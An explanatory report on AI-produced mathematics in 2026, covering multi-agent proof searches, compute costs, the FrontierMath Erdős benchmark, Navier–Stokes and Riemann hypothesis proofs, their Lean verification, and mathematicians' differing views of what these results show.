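Agents that share partial results aren't making independent attempts. Suppose a proof needs four lemmas (intermediate results), and an agent has a one in a hundred chance of proving each. The agent then has a one in a hundred million chance of proving all four in a single attempt, so ten thousand agents working separately would almost certainly all fail.

Now suppose the agents can recognize a correct lemma and pass it on. They need about 100 attempts per lemma on average, or 400 in all. With 2,500 attempts per lemma, they are almost certain to prove all four. The model is no better at any single step than before, but the agents can keep a proved lemma when an attempt at the next one fails.

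Sharing partial results among agents works only if the problem splits into parts and the agents can check them. An incorrect lemma that looks convincing could send thousands of agents in the same wrong direction. Sharing also helps little when a proof depends on one idea that the model produces once in a hundred million attempts, because there are no partial results to share.

OpenAI's agents cooperated in this way on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company divided its agents into groups whose members could message each other. It gave the groups different versions of the question, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof. Later, it used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and gave them to other groups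 as new prompts. The group that solved the problem had received such prompts.

Nearly 100 of the agents had already solved a related problem, for a fluid without viscosity, after about 50 hours of work. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. People made that decision and also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, so the run combined a large amount of compute with some human direction.

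### Persistence as a trained skill

More time helps only if the model uses it well. R1-Zero learned to do so during reinforcement learning, and developers have since deliberately extended the skill. Alexander Wei, who worked on the model behind OpenAI's 2025 olympiad result, told Scientific American that OpenAI had progressed from grade-school exercises, which take a skilled person seconds, to AIME problems, which take about ten minutes each, and then to olympiad problems, which take about 90 minutes. He used task length as one way to describe progress towards more general AI.

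A long run by a 2026 model therefore combines compute used while answering with compute used earlier to train the model to work at length. Giving GPT-4o the same number of tokens wouldn't be a fair test of persistence alone, because OpenAI hadn't trained it to work that way. This makes it harder to tell how much each kind of compute contributes, but it also rules out the simplest scaling explanation, that an unchanged model succeeds just because it runs longer.

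### Ten results for $2,000

The mathematics results of 2026 differ enormously in cost. In May, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points in the plane. The company hadn't trained the model specifically for mathematics or built a program around it to search through proof strategies.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released later in the year, was based on work by an internal version of its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at the prices of an existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That averages about $200 per result. Astra turned out to cost nearly twice as much per token, so the same tokens would cost closer to $4,000 at its prices.

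Neither figure measures the cost of getting one such result from a list of open problems. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged failures on other major problems. OpenAI didn't disclose how many there were or how much it spent on them. If it had tried 200 problems at $200 each, for example, the ten solutions would have cost $40,000 altogether.

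Even so, $200 buys far too little text for millions of attempts at a research problem, so Astra must have had a reasonable chance of solving each of these ten within a modest number of tries. Earlier models may also have been able to solve some of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable had since proved one of the results in their ordinary chat interfaces. OpenAI had already shown that the problem was solvable, which made it an obvious one to try, and choosing the right problem may help more than a great deal of extra compute.

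### A fixed set of problems at a fixed price

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that counts failures as well as successes. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 open problems from the hundreds that Paul Erdős posed or popularized, looking for ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and must submit a proof or disproof in Lean.

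GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved none, even though its tokens cost about half as much as Astra's, so the same budget bought roughly twice as many.

Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Epoch AI didn't yet know Astra's prices when it ran the test, so it used Sol's. At Astra's true prices, the failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. They later corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which removed one solution that had cost $405.

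Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to how the agent worked. These results cover both sets of attempts:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

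Extra spending helped, but the returns were small. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about eleven times as much as the benchmark run, and raised the number of solved problems from two to five. One of the three additional solutions was the $405 one that Epoch AI had already found and disallowed.

Repeated attempts probably helped little because Astra solved most of the problems either every time or never. It solved two every time, so repetition wasn't needed there. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. Astra never solved most of the other problems. If each of those 172 failed attempts had had even a 2% chance of success, the chance of all of them failing would have been only about 3%. Only three problems fell clearly in the middle, where a few more tries make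 the difference.

The comparison between models supports the same conclusion. On problems 74 and 126, Astra succeeded in all ten attempts, while the four other models failed in all eight of theirs. The two problems were included because Astra had solved them, which biases the comparison somewhat in its favor, but its later successes on them weren't part of that selection. The difference seems to come from Astra being a better model rather than from luck. Astra could be better because of more pretraining, more reinforcement learning or a change of method, and the test can't distinguish between these.

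The scores also depend on whether the model can write its proof in Lean, where a short argument can become very long if it relies on a theorem that nobody has formalized. The disproof of the distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Some failed attempts may have contained a correct idea that the model couldn't formalize before the money ran out.

By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. That is twelve more than Astra solved in Epoch AI's attempts, and OpenAI's October release accounts for many of them. The results in that release took about three hours of reasoning each. Astra's Erdős solutions took between 5 and 84 hours, but that includes writing the Lean proofs, so the times may not cover the same work.

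The short times suggest that OpenAI didn't need an exceptional run for each result, and that a stronger model can solve in hours what an earlier one couldn't solve in several attempts. But the times cover only the problems that were solved. To estimate the compute used for the whole release, we would also need to know how many problems OpenAI tried and how long it spent on the ones it didn't solve.

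### Ten thousand agents

The Navier–Stokes run was on a different scale, with about 10,000 agents working at once in the group that found the solution, according to OpenAI. They reached it about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. The work on this problem used about 2.7 million messages and 130 billion output tokens, out of about 300 billion tokens across all the problems in the effort.

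If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours in total, or about a century. Each would have written about 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages. The figures for individual agents must differ, because OpenAI moved agents between problems during the run. The earlier success on the fluid without viscosity took only about 5,000 agent-hours.

OpenAI executives said solving the problem cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, about 1,600 times the cost of Astra's ten earlier results. OpenAI used an unreleased model, and its own costs may be quite different from what it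 charges customers.

Persistence clearly mattered more here than in the $200 results, but the model had changed too. OpenAI had begun training the new model on 28 August, four days before the effort started, and described it as significantly more capable than Astra. During the run, OpenAI replaced it with a version that had trained for longer. OpenAI didn't report what 10,000 copies of Astra would have done with the same prompts, or what a single copy of the new model could do. Without either comparison, we can't tell how much of the success came from the number of agents.

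Even less is known about the compute behind the year's most famous result. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) notes that Alpöge had worked with internal Claude models. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, and independent mathematicians confirmed that it passes several proof checkers.

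The proof's length is a poor measure of the search that produced it. At an assumed ten tokens per line, the finished text would contain 170 million tokens, about 0.1% of what OpenAI's agents wrote while working on Navier–Stokes. The failed approaches and discarded drafts could have taken far more tokens. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that large computing resources were central to the proof, but notes that Alpöge hadn't disclosed how much he used.

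## Which techniques did the AI proofs of 2026 use?

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI describes it as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved.

A square grid is a good arrangement because some distances occur in many directions. For example, 65 equals 1² + 8² and also 4² + 7², so most points in a large grid have 16 others at distance √65. If we shrink the grid until that distance is one unit, n points give nearly 8n pairs. Larger grids allow distances with more directions, so the number of pairs per point keeps growing, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs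 stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

The disproof means that for some ε, arrangements with arbitrarily many points exceed this limit, so grids are far from optimal. It does not settle how much better than a grid an arrangement can be, but a 1984 theorem limits the number of pairs to at most a constant times n^(4/3).

The July result was also a disproof. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps that take in several numbers and return the same number of outputs, each given by a polynomial. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first.

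A counterexample of this kind is easy to check, even if it was hard to find. Anyone with algebra software can compute the determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output. The later results, by contrast, needed long proofs.

### Quantum parallel repetition

One of the ten results that OpenAI published in August, from its work with GPT-6 Astra, concerns games for two players who can't communicate. A referee sends Alice and Bob a question each and decides from their answers whether they win. Suppose their best strategy wins a single round 90% of the time. If they played 100 rounds independently, they would win all of them about 0.003% of the time. In parallel repetition, though, each player sees all 100 of their own questions before answering any, and can base an answer in one round on questions from other rounds.

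A game devised by the computer scientist Uriel Feige shows how much this can help. Two players each receive a random bit, then each names one of the players and states a bit. They win if their answers match and the stated bit is the one the named player received. One of them always has to guess, so they can win at most half the time. If they played two simultaneous rounds independently, they would win both at most a quarter of the time.

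But both players can name Alice in round one and Bob in round two. Alice states her first bit in both rounds, and Bob states his second bit in both. They then win both rounds whenever Alice's first bit equals Bob's second bit, which happens half the time, so their chance of winning both rounds is the same as their chance of winning one.

Ran Raz proved in the 1990s that the chance of winning every round still falls exponentially as the number of rounds grows. His proof doesn't apply to players who share entangled particles, who can coordinate their answers in ways that no shared plan allows. The computer scientist Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that their chance of winning every round also falls, at least at a polynomial rate. Yuen recalls in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that the exponential version stayed open for the next ten years.

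The two rates differ enormously. A polynomial bound of 1/n allows a 0.01% chance of winning 10,000 rounds, while an exponential bound of 0.99ⁿ allows about 2 in 10⁴⁴. (Both bounds are invented for illustration.)

Proofs in this area usually work by contradiction. The starting assumption is that the players win all the rounds too often. Then, among the cases in which they win a few chosen rounds, they must win some other round more often than is possible in a single game. The last step is to show that two players in a single game could recreate this situation themselves and so beat the best possible score.

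The last step is hard for entangled players because they have to recreate a shared quantum state that depends on both questions, but each player knows only one question and can operate only on their own particles. To analyse this, a mathematician can treat a noisy quantum state as part of a larger, noise-free state, called a purification. Every noisy state has many purifications. By Uhlmann's theorem, if two noisy states are close, an operation on the extra part alone can bring their purifications close together.

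Yuen reports that the new proof starts where his own stopped, and that its key step is this alignment of the states. The model found a suitable purification using the resolvent, which for a matrix A and a number z is the inverse of A − zI, where I is the identity matrix. It then showed that this purification works, using what he calls exotic calculations of matrix entropy. He thinks operator theorists and functional analysts probably already know these tools, at least collectively.

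The human contribution included Yuen's own theorem, which the model started from. A month earlier he had tried the problem with GPT-5.5, which made little progress. OpenAI's document on the model's reasoning states the problem and then goes straight to the resolvent, without explaining how the model arrived at it.

Yuen hadn't checked the proof when he wrote about it, within days of seeing it, but he presumed it was correct, partly because OpenAI was said to have a Lean version. He guessed that the calculations might take him an afternoon. He expected to need longer to understand why anyone would have tried this approach. The paper didn't help with that, because it explained routine preliminaries at length but introduced the crucial transformation in its fourth section without comment.

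### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u of a fluid changes over time:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is an outside force. The term (u·∇)u describes the fluid carrying its own motion along, and νΔu describes friction smoothing that motion out. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the fluid can't be compressed. The prize problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

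Energy gives too little control to rule out a breakdown, though it is the obvious quantity to use. If a solution is copied so that it is λ times faster and λ times smaller in every direction, the copy also solves the equations, provided time runs λ² times faster. Energy is proportional to speed squared times volume, so the copy has λ² × 1/λ³ = 1/λ times the energy of the original. A whirl a thousand times smaller and faster needs only a thousandth of the energy. A limited supply of energy therefore doesn't prevent motion from concentrating into smaller and smaller regions. Friction doesn't clearly prevent it either, because the friction term and the term that carries the motion along both grow by a factor of λ³ in the copy.

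The official statement of the problem allows a proof of breakdown to include an outside force f, as long as f is smooth. One can take any incompressible flow that breaks down, put it into the equations and solve for f, but the resulting force usually becomes infinite at the moment of breakdown too. The proof therefore needs a flow for which the other terms in the equations cancel well enough to keep f smooth, so the fluid's own motion has to drive the breakdown.

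In 2023, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa used this approach to construct a breakdown of the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, but their outside force had only limited smoothness. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that in September 2026, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers in which a perfectly smooth force makes certain fluid equations break down. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its agents had found a breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations with a force. These agents built on a solution that other agents had already found for a fluid without viscosity.

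The origin of the approach is disputed. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge had used a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denied all the allegations. If Buckmaster is right, the run began with a clue about which approach would work, even if the agents worked out the whole proof themselves.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced another solution, which Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's. It got little attention because Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

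Alpöge says that an earlier OpenAI result on the Ehrhart conjecture led him to expect that Navier–Stokes would be solved. The conjecture limits the volume of a convex shape whose center of mass is the only grid point inside it. When Alpöge worked through the case where the volume equals the limit, he saw that the model had accurately handled solutions to the Monge–Ampère equation, a difficult nonlinear equation. He took this as a sign that models could do the kind of analysis that fluids require.

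### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published results from the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it grouped the results into 372 families. The Next Web counted 722 manuscripts (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026), while Understanding AI counted 706 significant results. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors. Comparing the results with the 4,000 problems gives a rough idea of how often the model failed, but not an exact success rate, because one family can cover several problems.

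The quasi-Riemann hypothesis was one of the most important problems in the release. It concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

when the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1. A standard procedure extends the function to almost every other value of s. The function is zero at certain points, and apart from some well-understood ones, all of these zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis puts every one of them exactly at 1/2.

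The zeros determine how far the distribution of primes can deviate from what is expected. In the standard formula for a weighted count of the primes up to x, a zero with real part β contributes a wave whose height grows roughly like xᵝ. At x = 10¹², that height is about a million for a zero with real part 1/2 and a billion for one with real part 3/4.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that the real part of a zero never exceeds some fixed number below 1. Mathematicians have known since the 1890s that no zero has a real part very close to 1, but the region they could rule out became narrower higher up in the complex plane. In the classical version, its width at height t is a constant divided by log t, so it is half as wide at a height of 10¹² as at 10⁶, and the width approaches zero as t grows. Later improvements slowed the narrowing but did not stop it.

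Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said people had "toyed with" many of the ingredients in the quasi-Riemann proof but had never put them together. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes him as saying he never expected to see the result proved in his lifetime.

Another of OpenAI's arguments influenced what followed more directly. Alpöge praises OpenAI for quietly including what he calls "the Siegel argument", which he recognised as a version of a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969. The timeline of Alpöge's own proof begins with an entry about Stepanov's method on 6 October, the day of the release.

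### An earlier attempt on the zeros

In August, an unreleased Claude model from Anthropic had already raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. The model tried 650 ideas without success before coordinating about 60 subagents.

The model had been asked about the Riemann hypothesis and found this result along the way. Anthropic says that Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another of its mathematicians, examined the work and compared it with earlier research. Claude also worked with Eric Easley, another Anthropic employee, on a Lean version. Anthropic sent the paper to two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston.

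Anthropic said that it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. A result about the share of zeros wouldn't be enough, because even a share of 100%, in the sense that mathematicians use here, could leave infinitely many exceptions if they became rare enough. Alpöge's proof in November used a different approach.

### What Stepanov did in 1969

Stepanov proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for a simpler setting, where points on a curve over a finite number system replace the primes. André Weil had already proved it in the 1940s with deep methods from geometry, but Stepanov used little more than polynomials.

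In arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime q, x can take q values. For most polynomials f, f(x) should be a square for about half of them. Under the hypothesis for this setting, the number of such x differs from q/2 by at most a constant times √q.

Stepanov built another polynomial that is zero at every x he wanted to count. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, so its degree limits the count. The limit is much tighter if each x is a multiple root. For example, if the polynomial has degree 10,500 and each x is a root repeated 100 times, there can be at most 105 such x.

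The drawback of requiring higher multiplicity is that it forces the polynomial to have a larger degree. If each root counts m times, Stepanov's limit exceeds q/2 by roughly q/m + m, leaving out constants. If q is about a million, the excess is about 10,100 for both m = 100 and m = 10,000, but about 2,000 for m = 1,000, which is √q. The best multiplicity is therefore around √q, which gives the square root in the theorem.

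He needed only an upper limit, because the same construction also limits how many values of f(x) are non-squares. Squares and non-squares together account for nearly all q values, so if one group can't be much larger than expected, the other can't be much smaller.

This works because derivatives can detect a multiple root. For example, the polynomial (x − 3)² is zero at 3, and so is its derivative, 2(x − 3). Stepanov could require a root to have high multiplicity by making a series of derivatives equal zero there. Mathematicians had long hoped to adapt the argument to ordinary primes, but a whole number is a constant, so its derivative is zero whatever its factors are.

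### A substitute for the derivative

Divisibility is to whole numbers what multiplicity is to polynomials. A polynomial has a triple root at 3 if it is divisible by (x − 3)³, just as a whole number can be divisible by 7³. Size takes the place of degree, since a nonzero whole number can't be smaller than its divisors.

If a nonzero whole number N is divisible by 3¹⁵⁰ and by 7⁴⁰, for example, it must be greater than 10¹⁰⁵. Its logarithm is at least 150 log 3 + 40 log 7, so an upper limit on N gives an upper limit on a weighted sum over primes. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to good bounds on such sums. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes this tension between high divisibility and limited size as one of the central ideas of the proof.

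The proof then has to find suitable numbers without knowing in advance where the primes are. An entry from 9 October in Alpöge's timeline shows an early way to do this. It uses a theta function, an infinite sum whose exponents grow like the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on, on an elliptic curve with extra symmetry. Differentiating the function k times at zero, and dividing by a suitable constant, gives a number with remarkable divisibility. For certain primes p, the number is divisible by p raised to a power of about

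k/p + k/p³ + …

with a correction of the order of log k. For k = 1,000 and p = 7, the sum is about 146. The derivative acts on a function, where it makes sense, and the result is divisible by high powers of many primes at once.

These primes are inert, meaning they remain prime in a larger number system associated with the curve. For example, if that system includes i, the square root of −1, then 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). But 7 can't be factored this way, so it is inert.

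A single construction of this kind doesn't give enough multiplicity, so the full proof uses a chain of theta lifts, each of which adds more. A theta lift turns one automorphic form, a highly symmetric function, into another with a different group of symmetries. Alpöge says that once he and Claude had reached multiplicity 2 and saw that more lifts would increase it, he knew they would succeed.

### Who found what

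Alpöge contributed the plan. He had combined two ideas in a simplified setting to give a short proof of a famous theorem related to the Riemann hypothesis. He then steered the work towards a setting where a similar approach might apply to primes. He had also been looking for a determinant, a quantity computed from a table of numbers, that could serve the same purpose as Stepanov's polynomial.

Alpöge gives Claude the most credit for the length of the chain. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested applying about √X theta lifts in a row, which is a million for X = 10¹². Mathematicians who use theta lifts normally apply only a few, so Alpöge expects the number to astonish them. He adds that in hindsight it could hardly have been different, since each lift imitates one unit of multiplicity and Stepanov's best multiplicity was also about a square root.

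Claude also did much of the technical work with automorphic forms on larger groups, an area where Alpöge says he has little mastery. It is hard to tell exactly who did what, because the main evidence is Alpöge's own account and he can't yet judge every step Claude supplied. He also warns that parts of his timeline paraphrase a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense". The overall strategy was at least partly his, and it used tools that people had developed over decades in many areas of number theory.

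### From a one-sided bound to the hypothesis

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide that links each step to the Lean code, divides the argument into three parts. The first and hardest produces an upper bound on sums over primes. The basic sum is

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

where n runs up to y. The weight Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise, and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The last two terms subtract what the primes would contribute if they followed their expected distribution. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of the constant log 2π, apart from a tiny correction.

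The proof establishes that bound indirectly. It shows that combinations of such sums, with weights that depend on a number's remainder after division, stay below x^(1/2+9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. This holds for every x in certain windows from Y to Y^(3/2), and such windows exist for arbitrarily large Y. The argument uses the chains of theta lifts and results about Galois representations, which encode the symmetries of the solutions to equations.

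The second part assumes that a zero lies to the right of 1/2 and shows that this contradicts the bound. If ε is small enough, such a zero makes the sum swing up and down, eventually by more than x^(1/2+9ε) as x increases. An upper bound on the sum is therefore enough to rule out the zero, without a lower bound. The proof uses the Mellin transform, an integral that turns the effect of each zero into a pole, a point where a function becomes infinite. Taking high derivatives of the transform gives more weight to the windows where the bound holds.

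The last part of the proof uses a known symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs each zero ρ with another at 1 − ρ. If a zero had real part 0.4, its partner would have real part 0.6, which the second part of the proof rules out. Every zero must therefore have real part 1/2. The same argument works for Dirichlet L-functions, related functions that describe primes with a given remainder, such as those that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4.

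### Checking 17 million lines

Lean has a small program called the kernel, which checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. The rest of Lean can be large and complicated, because a mistake there can't get a false proof past a correct kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

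In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that when he ran the proof at the University of Waterloo, all 175,187 files compiled and Lean's kernel accepted every one. An independently written kernel called nanoda checked the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results on which the five final theorems depend and found no errors. The theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof does not add any unproved assumptions as axioms.

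It was just as important to check that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorem uses Mathlib's existing definition. Mathematicians read that definition themselves, and software confirmed that the proof hadn't altered it.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they declared "full confidence" in the result. They had run the checkers on an exported copy of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. These checks leave very little room for a logical error, though some of the slowest tests were still running the next day.

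The proof covers only the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions. Many mathematicians use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for a much larger family of functions. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to some of this larger family, but Root.cz reports that the new Lean code takes three outside theorems as axioms. Checkers had confirmed that the code compiles, but not yet that the axioms match the published theorems.

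### Making the proof readable

The proof is long mostly because Lean's library lacked material the proof needed. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code, and the rest builds tools for it, including well-established theories that nobody had formalized before. An earlier Claude project had the same problem. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to formalize Fermat's last theorem, which was proved in the 1990s.

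Press reports also repeated Alpöge's remark that a written version had passed 250,000 pages. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 23 November he said the remark was a joke, but acknowledged that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material.

Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorems didn't use, but this removed only about 8%, and the shorter version didn't compile. Two days later, on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version with about 76,000 lines. They had Claude replace definitions with their full contents, which turned the proof into one long chain of steps. This exposed repetitions that had been scattered across thousands of files, which Claude could remove before condensing the proof again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code, while people gave directions and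 suggestions.

Rubinstein checked this version too. Six kernels accepted it, and a comparison tool confirmed that its five theorems match the originals. A correct proof of 76,000 lines is still hard to learn from, because Lean code includes every detail but rarely the reason for a step.

Mathematicians have explained more of the second half of the argument than the first. Rubinstein used Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini to prepare a 265-page account in ordinary mathematical language. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality for a weighted sum over prime powers, and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. Lean has verified the complete proof, so the gap is in the written explanation.

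On 2 December, the mathematician Olga Holtz published a much shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026). It needs an upper bound only on an average of a sum over inert primes, taken at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. These widely spaced points are enough to detect any zero to the right of 1/2. But Holtz doesn't derive the bound, for which Alpöge and Claude needed the long chains of theta lifts.

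### A draft written without AI

Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. He had shared his work with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, according to Understanding AI. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, made Masullo's 900-page draft public a few hours after Alpöge released his proof.

Masullo said the announcement had led him to release the paper early. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that the paper was incomplete and had gaps in its logic. If mathematicians can fill those gaps, the draft will show that people could reach the same theorem without AI. The draft has no Lean version for a computer to check, so mathematicians have to check the 900 pages themselves.

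## Why do mathematicians disagree about whether fundamental obstacles have fallen?

Mathematicians mostly accept that the famous AI proofs of 2026 are correct. They disagree about what obstacles the AI systems had to overcome to find them, and some think it is too early to say. They often commented on different results, months apart, so some of the apparent disagreement isn't real.

### What the mathematicians have said

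Thomas Bloom wrote about the disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May, after reviewing the model's full output, and Marcus reprints his explanation in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*. Most people who had worked on the conjecture shared Erdős's belief that it was true, so they looked for a proof. The model used existing techniques to look for a counterexample. Bloom credited its "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of technical machinery, which let it persevere where a person might have decided the idea wasn't worth the time.

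Jonathan Keating took a similar view of October's quasi-Riemann proof. He thought people might have lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to combine its familiar ingredients. But he told Hindustan Times that, on first impression, November's Riemann proof seemed to use "completely different ingredients" and was several orders of magnitude more shocking.

Roberts reports in *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* that Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said the quasi-Riemann proof would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics. Kontorovich's judgement is compatible with Keating's, because a mathematician can do work of that standard by combining known tools in a way that nobody else has managed.

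In a news report excerpted on the blog Off the Kuff, Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". It seemed clear to him that Alpöge had played a central part in choosing which ideas Claude explored.

James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much of the Riemann proof was deep new theory and how much was existing technique. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify it, said mathematicians knew the proof was correct but "just don't know what the proof is". He had told Fortune (2026) in July that understanding means making an idea fit in your brain so well that you could regenerate the result from it. For example, he doesn't need a calculator to know that 131 × 137 can't be four million, because two odd numbers never multiply to an even one.

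Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" to prove it. In the full sentence, quoted by Understanding AI, he also allowed for a new connection between two previously unconnected areas.

After the proof appeared, Tao said that it would take time to digest and that there was at least a human author to consult, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, a column in The New Indian Express, quotes a harsher remark from Tao, that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically", and reports that he compared the work to strip-mining. The column doesn't give the date or setting, so he may have been talking about an earlier result. Neither remark settles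 whether the proof contains the new mathematics that he expected.

The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, worries instead that within a decade or two the literature could grow enormously while no human community truly understands it. That could happen even if every AI proof used only old methods. Gowers had twice put a lot of work into a problem, only for GPT-5.6 Pro to solve it on the first try.

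### Four kinds of obstacle

An unsolved problem can be hard for at least four reasons, and the year's results fit them unevenly.

| What stood in the way | Results of 2026 that fit |
|---|---|
| A proved barrier | None of the famous ones |
| A missing concept | Possibly the Riemann hypothesis |
| A direction nobody thought worth trying | Unit distances, quantum parallel repetition, quasi-Riemann |
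| An argument too long or too broad for one person | Navier–Stokes, Riemann |

A barrier, in the strict sense, is a theorem that a whole class of techniques can't solve a given problem. Nobody can overturn such a theorem, but someone may find a technique outside the class. Tao published a barrier for fluids in 2016. He altered the Navier–Stokes equations in a way that preserved the energy law and the usual estimates, then showed that the altered fluid can break down. Any proof that real fluids stay smooth must therefore use some finer feature of the equations. This barrier blocks only proofs of smoothness, so OpenAI's agents didn't have to get around it to prove that a fluid can break down.

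The best-known barriers concern P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. That question was still open at the end of November.

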